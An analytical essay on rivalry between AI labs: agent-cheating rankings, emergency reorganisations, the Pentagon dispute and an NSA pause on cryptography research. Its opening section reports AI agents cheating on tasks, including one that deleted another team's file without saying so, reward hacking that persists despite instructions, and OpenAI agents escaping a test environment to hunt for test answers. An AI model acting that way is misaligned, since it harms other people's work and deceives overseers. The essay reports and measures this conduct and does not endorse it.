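On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

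| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in a ranking of how little AI agents cheat, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were near the bottom. OpenAI's good result doesn't mean it has solved the problem. In July, a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security test.

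The variation among Google's models is the most useful part of the table for anyone who wants to change what labs build. Gray Swan dated its reports on Neon and Hydrogen six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. If one company can release two such different models in a week, the cheating rate probably depends on training decisions, not only on how advanced the company's methods are.

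A public score can help a customer who wants to hand real work to an agent choose between models, and it gives staff who want more effort on honest behaviour a number to bring to a meeting. Customers have few other ways to influence cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists tests in which the cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions and still 80% after the testers added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95% when they asked for only the methods that the task's designer intended. These figures may rest on few attempts, but they suggest that instructions are a poor substitute for better training.

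The score can't show why a model behaves well, and cheating is hard to count. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants detectable cheats in the tasks so that a program can count them. The UK's AISI treats its own counts as lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss some cases. Even a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 incidents in a million real jobs.

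Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that labs can't train on them. Labs can still train on similar scenarios, and they will have more reason to as the ranking becomes better known. A falling score could then mean that models have become more honest, or that they have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating Gray Swan tests for.

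## How rivalry pulls labs towards the same capabilities

Public rankings show a lab's managers where rivals are ahead, and the managers' response changes what the lab builds next. Rivalry between the warhead laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore encouraged variety, because an informal rule discouraged Livermore from repeating Los Alamos's work. AI labs have no such rule, and they sell to many of the same customers. A rival's success also shows that a capability is possible and that people want it, so staff who had argued for it and lost can raise it again with better evidence.

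### A rumour and two emergency orders

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. In mid-November Sam Altman heard rumours of the project and immediately ordered staff to hurry out a competing product, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites four people familiar with the matter. The fuller version of the report in Daily Sabah says OpenAI had considered launching an assistant alongside its GPT-4 model in March 2023. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the rumour brought the launch forward by three or four months.

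Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, when ChatGPT launched, but had offered it to only a few people. Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because it still had too many problems (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Instead, Pichai declared a "code red" in December 2022. Google reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI prototypes and products, according to a New York Times report quoted in ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*.

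The work those teams dropped is harder to trace than the work they started. Slides obtained by the New York Times, whose report Deccan Herald reprinted, set out plans for more than 20 products in 2023, including image tools, a search engine with chatbot features and several programs for writing code. Google wanted the search chatbot to be accurate and avoid misinformation. For other products it accepted a lower standard, and would try to curb problems such as hate speech and dangerous content without promising to prevent them. A Google spokesperson, Lily Lin, said the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

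Three years later, OpenAI was the one reacting to Google. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a code red memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and wanted to delay other work, such as autonomous agents and advertising. The Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the work to be delayed also included health and shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told Fortune (2025) that a code red is a way to decide what the company can put off.

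OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Its executives denied that the model was a response to Gemini 3, saying they had been working on it for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). That is believable, since a leading model takes longer than ten days to train and test. The order could change how many people worked on ChatGPT and perhaps when GPT-5.2 came out, but most decisions about what the model could do came earlier.

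The delays were also short, at least for advertising. By mid-January 2026, OpenAI had confirmed plans to test adverts in ChatGPT, according to SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026*. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that by then Altman had said Gemini 3 hurt less than he feared, and that he expected to end the code red that month.

Competition from Anthropic caused a more lasting change at OpenAI. In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code that became popular with business customers. In March 2026 Simo told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI must not be "distracted by side quests", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Altman and Mark Chen reviewed the company's projects for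 work to drop. Besides closing the Sora app, OpenAI decided not to offer video generation inside ChatGPT and gave up handling purchases for shoppers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

OpenAI postponed its adverts by a few weeks but abandoned a video product. Even dropping the product mostly changed who in the industry would build video generators, as Google kept making them and considers itself a leader in them.

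The December order may also have targeted the wrong rival. OpenAI worked to defend its chatbot against Google, and apparently held back some work on agents, while Anthropic was pulling ahead with an agent. Google had made a similar mistake the summer before.

### Google's year behind in coding

Three Google DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously to Fortune, blamed the lab's troubles on its failure to prioritise coding (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents.

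Google included code-writing tools in its plans for 2023 and made a deal for the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025. But chatbots were an obvious threat to search, which paid for nearly everything else Google did, while coding tools looked like a product for programmers. That changed when Anthropic used the technology behind Claude Code to build Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for people who don't program. As a result, a lab that was behind in coding was now behind in office work too.

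Gemini 3 was arguably the best model in the world when Google released it in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, a person familiar with the meeting told Reuters (*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Brin no longer has an executive title, but the same person said he used his standing as a founder to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help.

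In May Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised it for the following month. Google missed that date and another in mid-July. Two people told Reuters that Google had put off its new flagship model for two months because internal tests showed it trailing in coding and other areas. Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote on 7 August that Google had silently cancelled 3.5 Pro. Three days later Fortune published a Google spokesperson's statement that the model was still in testing.

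Meanwhile the lab was losing senior people. In June Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. On 5 August Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive to become its chair. News came the same day that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a joint leader of Gemini, was leaving to found a start-up with three other prominent researchers.

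Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's deputy, took over without the title of chief executive and reports directly to Pichai. He oversees Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams serving developers, according to 9to5Google (2026). 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, says a Google spokesperson confirmed that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. Several non-technical teams moved from DeepMind into the parent company.

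DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to California and that the lab was losing its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy and Hassabis would stay in London. The spokesperson conceded that Google had to improve in coding and agents, and said its teams were focused on that. Google did not answer Reuters' questions about Brin's involvement, the changes to DeepMind's structure or the staff's concerns.

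Kan and colleagues thought the reorganisation came too late. They considered whether Google could recover by having a new team start afresh, perhaps absorbing a start-up, but dismissed the idea because they blamed Google's slow, bureaucratic and timid culture more than any individual. Twelve weeks after the reorganisation, Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis ranked third overall and about level with Anthropic's best models as a coding agent.

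The reorganisation probably contributed less to this than its timing suggests. Google had said before August that it was already training Gemini 4, and five people told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, so he was in charge of Gemini during both the slump and the recovery. The push on coding probably began before the reorganisation too. Five days after it, Fortune quoted one engineer as saying that coding was now in "big focus", but Brin had already spent months urging staff to catch up.

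Google finished hiring from Mechanize, a start-up that makes training tasks for coding agents, by mid-September. In October Pichai said DeepMind's frontier research had first claim on the company's chips. The twelve weeks between August and October were long enough for a good deal of post-training, where much of a model's coding skill comes from. But outsiders can't tell how much the new people, tasks or chips contributed to Gemini 4.

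The shift in influence may matter more in the long run. Under Hassabis, DeepMind worked on a wider range of research than its rivals. Reuters reported in 2025 that he opposed some efforts that could have brought in revenue, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. An engineer told Fortune that when something at Google isn't working, the usual remedy is a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A lab reorganised to catch up in coding has fewer senior people whose job is to ask whether it should work on something else.

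### How long catching up takes

Gemini 4 Neon arrived about a year after the Claude Code update that had changed the market. Other capabilities have spread faster.

| Capability | Released first | Matched by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | OpenAI's ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anthropic's Claude, March 2023 | 3½ months |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
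| Reasoning model | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5½ months |
| Strong coding agent | Anthropic's Claude Code update, late 2025 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | about a year |

These gaps measure the time between releases, so they can overstate or understate how far behind a lab was. Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out, so its 3½-month gap was mainly a delay in releasing it. A product that matches another on tests may still be worse to use.

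Anthropic's reasoning model is a clear example of one lab following another. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that around late 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success. Other labs may have been moving towards similar models anyway, but in this case the sources gave a rival's result as the reason for the change.

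DeepSeek's case is less clear. The Chinese company published the reinforcement learning method it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared. It might well have reached a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, though perhaps a little later. This is better evidence for technological determinism than Anthropic's change of plan, because DeepSeek had chosen much of the method independently. However, DeepSeek published R1's weights, while OpenAI sold access to o1, so only OpenAI could later withdraw its model.

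Chinese labs have since overtaken some American ones, at least for a time. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Fortune in August 2026 that one or two leading Chinese labs were ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's strongest released model at the time.

People also carry capabilities between labs. Kan and colleagues describe an engineer known as Tibo, who left Google after nine years to join OpenAI in July 2024, jointly led its original coding agent team and now heads Codex, its coding product. OpenAI therefore gained some of the people who could have helped Google catch up.

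None of these decisions kept a capability out of a lab for much longer than a year. That supports the view that politics affects when labs build capabilities more than which ones they build. But the sample is biased towards this view, because a table of labs catching up can include only capabilities that two labs eventually built, so it leaves out work that every lab dropped at about the same time. The most likely places to find such work are OpenAI's side quests and DeepMind's wider research, but nobody has compiled a list.

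### The feud between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have a personal quarrel as well as a commercial rivalry. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with about a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. In a Financial Times commentary, *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) argues that the split has led to a race towards ever more powerful models.

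Some of the quarrel was over ordinary matters of power and credit, and it helped to decide who built the early GPT models. The Wall Street Journal described it in an article, republished by To Vima, based on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the leaders. When OpenAI began its work on language models, co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to take part, but Amodei, then research director, refused to let him. Amodei's sister Daniela, who jointly led the project, offered to resign from it if Brockman joined, and Altman gave way. In November 2019 Altman told the board that he was promoting Amodei, who had promised in return to stop disparaging colleagues' projects he didn't believe in.

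Amodei and Brockman also disagreed about what an AI company is for. In 2017 Amodei hired an adviser who suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and governments. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling advanced AI to governments, and Amodei considered resigning. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's summary of an account in The Atlantic based on more than 150 interviews, quotes an email in which Amodei warned that the plan would intensify an arms race. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling advanced AI to any country.

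Before he left OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished market companies, which do good by selling useful products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Anthropic has since become a very large seller of coding tools, OpenAI has reorganised itself to compete with those tools, and the two companies now sell much the same products.

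OpenAI and Anthropic's shared history explains part of this similarity. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei argued in a paper called "Big Blob of Compute" that machine intelligence was mainly a matter of scale. He and the colleagues who left with him to found Anthropic kept that belief, so the two labs began with the same technical bet and many of the same methods.

The feud between Altman and Amodei seems to affect their companies' timing and tone more than their direction. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena leaderboard, told Reuters that each time Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, "and vice versa." Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives. But Google, which has no such quarrel with either company, also declared an emergency, moved its staff and pursued the same coding customers. If Altman and Amodei had parted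 on good terms, their companies would probably both still be selling coding agents, but ChatGPT might have come out later, in March 2023, and with more testing.

### A model of the race

Distrust between rivals can make a race more dangerous even if it doesn't change what they are racing to build. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They assumed that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything, and that caution slows a team down.

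In a simple version of the model, each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of caution, also between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its caution, and the fastest team wins. If the winner's caution is 0.8, there is a 20% chance that its AI causes a disaster for everybody. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth something in between, depending on how hostile the teams are, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. With total enmity, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

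Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.3. With total enmity, the weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it would abandon nearly all caution for any chance of winning. For the leader to stay ahead, its caution level can be at most 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that each team thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own. If the leader's caution is 0.6, losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the weaker team. To win, that team would have to cut its caution to just under 0.3, which would also be worth about 0.3. It gains nothing by racing, so the leader can keep its caution at 0.6. Halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%.

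Teams may also not know anyone's skill, including their own. Two equally cautious teams then each have a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its caution by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, but its victory becomes slightly more dangerous. Under total enmity, these effects balance when caution is 0.5. With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks, and caution falls to 0.2. The table gives the average chance of disaster under total enmity.

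| Teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everybody knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In this example, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, and also when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is far ahead can relax, but teams that know they are close cut their caution to almost nothing, and on average the second effect is larger. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger falls when skill matters more. If skill ranged from 0 to 2 in this example, two teams that didn't know where they stood would have no reason to cut caution.

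The percentages can't be used to judge real risks, because they follow from numbers chosen for convenience. The assumptions are more useful, and today's labs fit some much better than others.

The assumption of a single winner has fitted badly so far. Labs have caught up with each other within months, so those that came second have lost customers but stayed in the race. The assumption would fit better if AI could speed up its own development so much that a small lead became permanent. Brin has pushed Google's resources towards AI that can do this, and Kan and colleagues criticised the company for not believing in it strongly enough. Lab leaders who believe the next lead will be decisive will take the risks the model predicts, even if they are wrong.

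Caution does slow labs down in some cases. Anthropic lost the chance to release the first popular chatbot by holding Claude back, and Google moved trust and safety staff to product work in 2022. But the model leaves out the harm that a lab's carelessness does to the lab itself. Google's AI search summaries became notorious for telling people to eat glue and rocks. A race for customers can also encourage safety work that customers find useful. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2, released during its code red, was better than earlier models on nearly every measure of safety. The model is a better description of other safety work, such as guarding against rare disasters in ways no customer would notice.

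The ChatGPT story fits the result about knowledge closely. Anthropic was being cautious, but a rumour that it had a chatbot was enough to make OpenAI hurry. Labs now learn a lot about each other's released models from public tests, but much less about each other's internal models. If labs publish more about dangerous capabilities, as some people want, their rivals will probably read it too.

A shared minimum for caution would avoid this problem. In the earlier example of two teams with a skill gap of 0.3 and total enmity, requiring both to keep their caution at 0.9 would cut the chance of disaster from 70% to 10%. The stronger team would still win, because equal caution leaves the skill gap unchanged, and neither team would be worse off. The weaker team would still be tempted to cheat, since it could win by cutting its caution to just under 0.6. A promise between rivals who distrust each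 other as much as Altman and Amodei do is therefore unreliable unless somebody else can check that both are keeping it.

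## What investors, customers and governments ask for

Rivals who distrust each other may need an outsider to check on them, and outsiders already influence the labs in several ways. Customers and investors pay for some capabilities. Governments, and sometimes the labs themselves, restrict who may use a capability that already exists. More rarely, an official asks a lab not to pursue a line of work. Payment usually changes what a lab trains its next model to do, while a restriction on use may leave training unchanged.

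### A machine for each armed service

For decades the American military was one of the main customers for AI research. In 1983 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence over ten years. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes an early disagreement between two DARPA managers. Robert Kahn, who ran computing research, wanted to fund general advances in chips, computer design and AI software, and expected uses to follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for machines it could picture.

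Cooper largely got his way. DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle at sea. Giving each service its own system was good politics, and it also favoured particular kinds of AI. The pilot's assistant and the naval system both needed specialists' knowledge, which suited expert systems, and the vehicle needed computer vision.

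The vehicle shows how a customer's deadlines can narrow research. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to demonstrate it on a road near Denver on set dates, so its engineers concentrated on getting down that road. They had little time to build in the more ambitious vision research that universities were doing with the same programme's money. The vehicle did follow the road, at little more than walking pace in 1985 and faster later, but DARPA gave up on it before the decade ended. The programme's more lasting contribution was arguably to computers with many processors working at once, which was closer to what Kahn had wanted to fund.

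### From public money to company money

Companies have replaced government as the main funders of the most advanced AI. *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, gives figures for this change. About 21% of new American PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2021, American government agencies outside defence allocated about $1.5 billion to academic AI research, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI.

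According to a newer count in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. The index counts models that its compilers consider notable, not only the largest ones, which universities can least afford, so the 2023 figure does not mean that universities had recovered since 2021.

Who pays for research matters because companies and universities have different reasons to support alternatives to the dominant technology. Klinger and colleagues, who compared the variety of research in companies and universities, reviewed several economic models of the problem. In one, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining a second-best alternative. Society would benefit if some maintained the alternative in case the dominant technology has a serious flaw, but they would bear the whole cost of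 a benefit that everybody shares. In another, each discovery builds on the last, and firms race to do the research that will be profitable soonest, even if a slower line of research would lead to greater advances.

The results of these models hold even if nobody is foolish or greedy. A government could pay for alternatives for the same reason it pays for flood defences. But the DARPA example suggests it might not, because a public agency that has to justify its budget each year may want a successful demonstration as badly as a company wants a sale.

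### What Anthropic sells and what it owes

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing of 2 November that Fortune reported. Adjusted for inflation, it took in roughly the ten-year budget of Strategic Computing every two weeks.

Most of Anthropic's revenue appears to come from organisations. In 2025 its executives put the share from business customers at around 80%. When the company raised money in February 2026, it said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year and that Claude Code accounted for more than $2.5 billion of it, or about 18%. That figure understates the share from coding, since many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools and pay those companies. Claude Code has grown considerably since, so these figures are only a rough guide.

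A lab with such customers has an obvious reason to train its next model on software and office tasks, even if the customers don't ask for anything specific. When businesses move their spending to the coding agent that fails least often, as they did in late 2025, managers at every lab can see it in the sales figures.

Anthropic's spending commitments to suppliers may influence it as much as its customers do. In the same filing, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit in the previous one, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Long contracts are cheaper, so a lab has good reason to sign them, but it then has to earn the money to pay for them, whatever its researchers want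 to work on next.

Fixed payments for chips can narrow a lab's choice of what to build, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab can either improve its coding agent, which will certainly bring in $80 billion next year, or build an AI tutor, which is equally likely to bring in $140 billion or $40 billion. The tutor would bring in $90 billion on average. If the lab rents its chips by the month, it can try the tutor and cut back if schools don't buy it. If it has promised to pay $60 billion for chips whatever happens, a failed tutor leaves it $20 billion short before it pays any salaries. Its managers will probably stay with coding, though nobody has told them to and they expect the tutor to bring in more on average.

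The example exaggerates the constraint in some ways. Chips can train a tutor as easily as a coding agent, so the contracts require the lab to earn money but not to build a particular product. A lab can also rent out chips it doesn't need, as SpaceX does, and investors may cover a bad year. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which gives it another source of cash. But investors who expect growth to continue at its recent pace are unlikely to be patient with a product that has no customers yet, so the extra cash probably loosens the constraint less than it seems to.

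Investors also have to consider what governments will allow. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that it would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI had already trained the model, so it satisfied both audiences entirely by controlling access.

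### The Pentagon's terms

Governments buy AI as well as regulating it. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and said the models refused less often when working with classified material. Anthropic made this change because a customer needed it. In July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

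In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. Pentagon officials said they had no plans to use AI for either, but that the law should set the limits and a supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

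Dario Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, giving a different reason for each exception. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on research to make them more reliable. Anthropic was therefore refusing this use of its models while offering to help improve the capability.

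The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. Courts have disagreed about whether it could lawfully do so, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

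xAI signed an agreement allowing any lawful use of its models, including on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. That agreement also allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared OpenAI staff involved. In the wording OpenAI published, the limit on weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The Pentagon writes department policy, so that limit is weaker than the one Anthropic had asked for. After criticism, Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance.

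So far the dispute seems to have changed who supplies the Pentagon much more than what anyone builds. Nobody has reported that Anthropic trained a model differently because of it, or that OpenAI had to build a new capability to replace Anthropic. Anthropic's contract had a ceiling of $200 million, about what the company took in every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic far more if Pentagon contractors also drop Claude, but its revenue kept growing.

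One part of the appeals ruling could still affect the technology. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every lab has that ability, because it controls post-training and can update a model after selling it. If the government takes the argument seriously, it has reason to prefer models that it can run itself and that the supplier cannot alter, such as those with published weights. That would be a demand about the form of AI, and it would apply to companies that never argued with the Pentagon at all. (Some of the labs' own employees have objected to military contracts for quite different reasons.)

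### A request to stop

Outside influence is strongest when it takes the form of a request not to do the work. A recent example concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. The companies were quite open about this research in the summer. In July Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described how its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack threatened a system in use.

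Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government, but they did not name the schemes. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a Financial Times report that RSA-2048, the standard behind most secure websites, was not compromised.

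Accounts of the government's requests come mostly from unnamed people. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Two people told Reuters that Google's cryptography work had also come to a standstill in November, and one of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October (reprinted in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

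Anthropic and OpenAI have been less direct, and their statement announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. The NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), published on 8 December.

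The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's own order. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Faisal dates the order to mid-November and says Chen's reason was that a breakthrough could "melt the internet." Chen could have given the order without a request from the NSA, but Altman has said publicly that it is the government's job to decide how this work is done.

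Anthropic published four more papers on 30 November, more than a month after its pause had reportedly begun. They describe a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Either the work was finished before the pause, or the pause covered only attacks on cryptography that people already depend on. The second explanation would make sense, because the algorithm needs a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

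The NSA was also considering permanent rules, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. Researchers would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would get a first look at any important discovery, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. The limit on customers would restrict use, while the first look would change only who learns of a result and when. The clearances would determine who can do the research, and many of the labs' experts are foreign. One of the people said some cryptographers outside the United States feared that the government would classify their own work and forbid them to read it.

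### What a pause can stop

Even a complete pause would leave much of the capability in place. Nobody has reported that the labs trained a model specifically to break codes. The ability seems to have come with general progress in mathematics, much as Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came with progress in coding. Each new model will be better able to break codes, even if the labs stop asking models to do it.

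Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks that halting this research at the three leading labs gains between a few months and a year or two of time. He supports letting the government decide, but lists the drawbacks of waiting. Defenders don't learn which schemes are weak, which makes it harder to persuade anyone to replace them. If the labs resumed later with stronger models, they might also break several things in quick succession. Nuclear test bans had at least partly the opposite effect, because weapon designers' skills could fade while they weren't testing.

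VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He did not name the models or the companies, and no other outlet has confirmed his report. If he is right, the government already has some say over which models are released and in what form, without a published rule that anyone could contest.

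### An earlier attempt

The NSA had earlier tried to control academic cryptography research. In the 1970s, mathematicians at Stanford and MIT invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key. Steven Levy tells the story in *Crypto* (2001). In 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to an engineering society warning that presenting such papers might break arms export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted alone. That autumn, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers at a conference himself, because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend.

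The NSA tried other means as well. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, but withdrew the order after his university protested. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, learned that the National Science Foundation would not fund part of a proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected because he suspected that the NSA's funding would give it the right to classify the results.

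Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then negotiated. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them, and some did. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. Open research continued to grow and produced methods that later protected online banking. In the 1990s the government also tried and failed to restrict the export of strong encryption programs.

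The agency is in a stronger position today than in 1980, when the researchers were scattered over many universities, had tenure, and needed only pencil, paper and a modest computer. The work that alarmed officials in 2026 depends on models that a handful of companies control, so the agency could stop most of it in the United States with three phone calls. Those companies also want government customers and permission to sell their models. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though nobody has reported that this made the companies more cooperative.

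Its weakness is that it does not stop research abroad. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the people who described the pause to Reuters said that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Mowshowitz guesses that a Chinese model would take about twelve months to make a comparable discovery.

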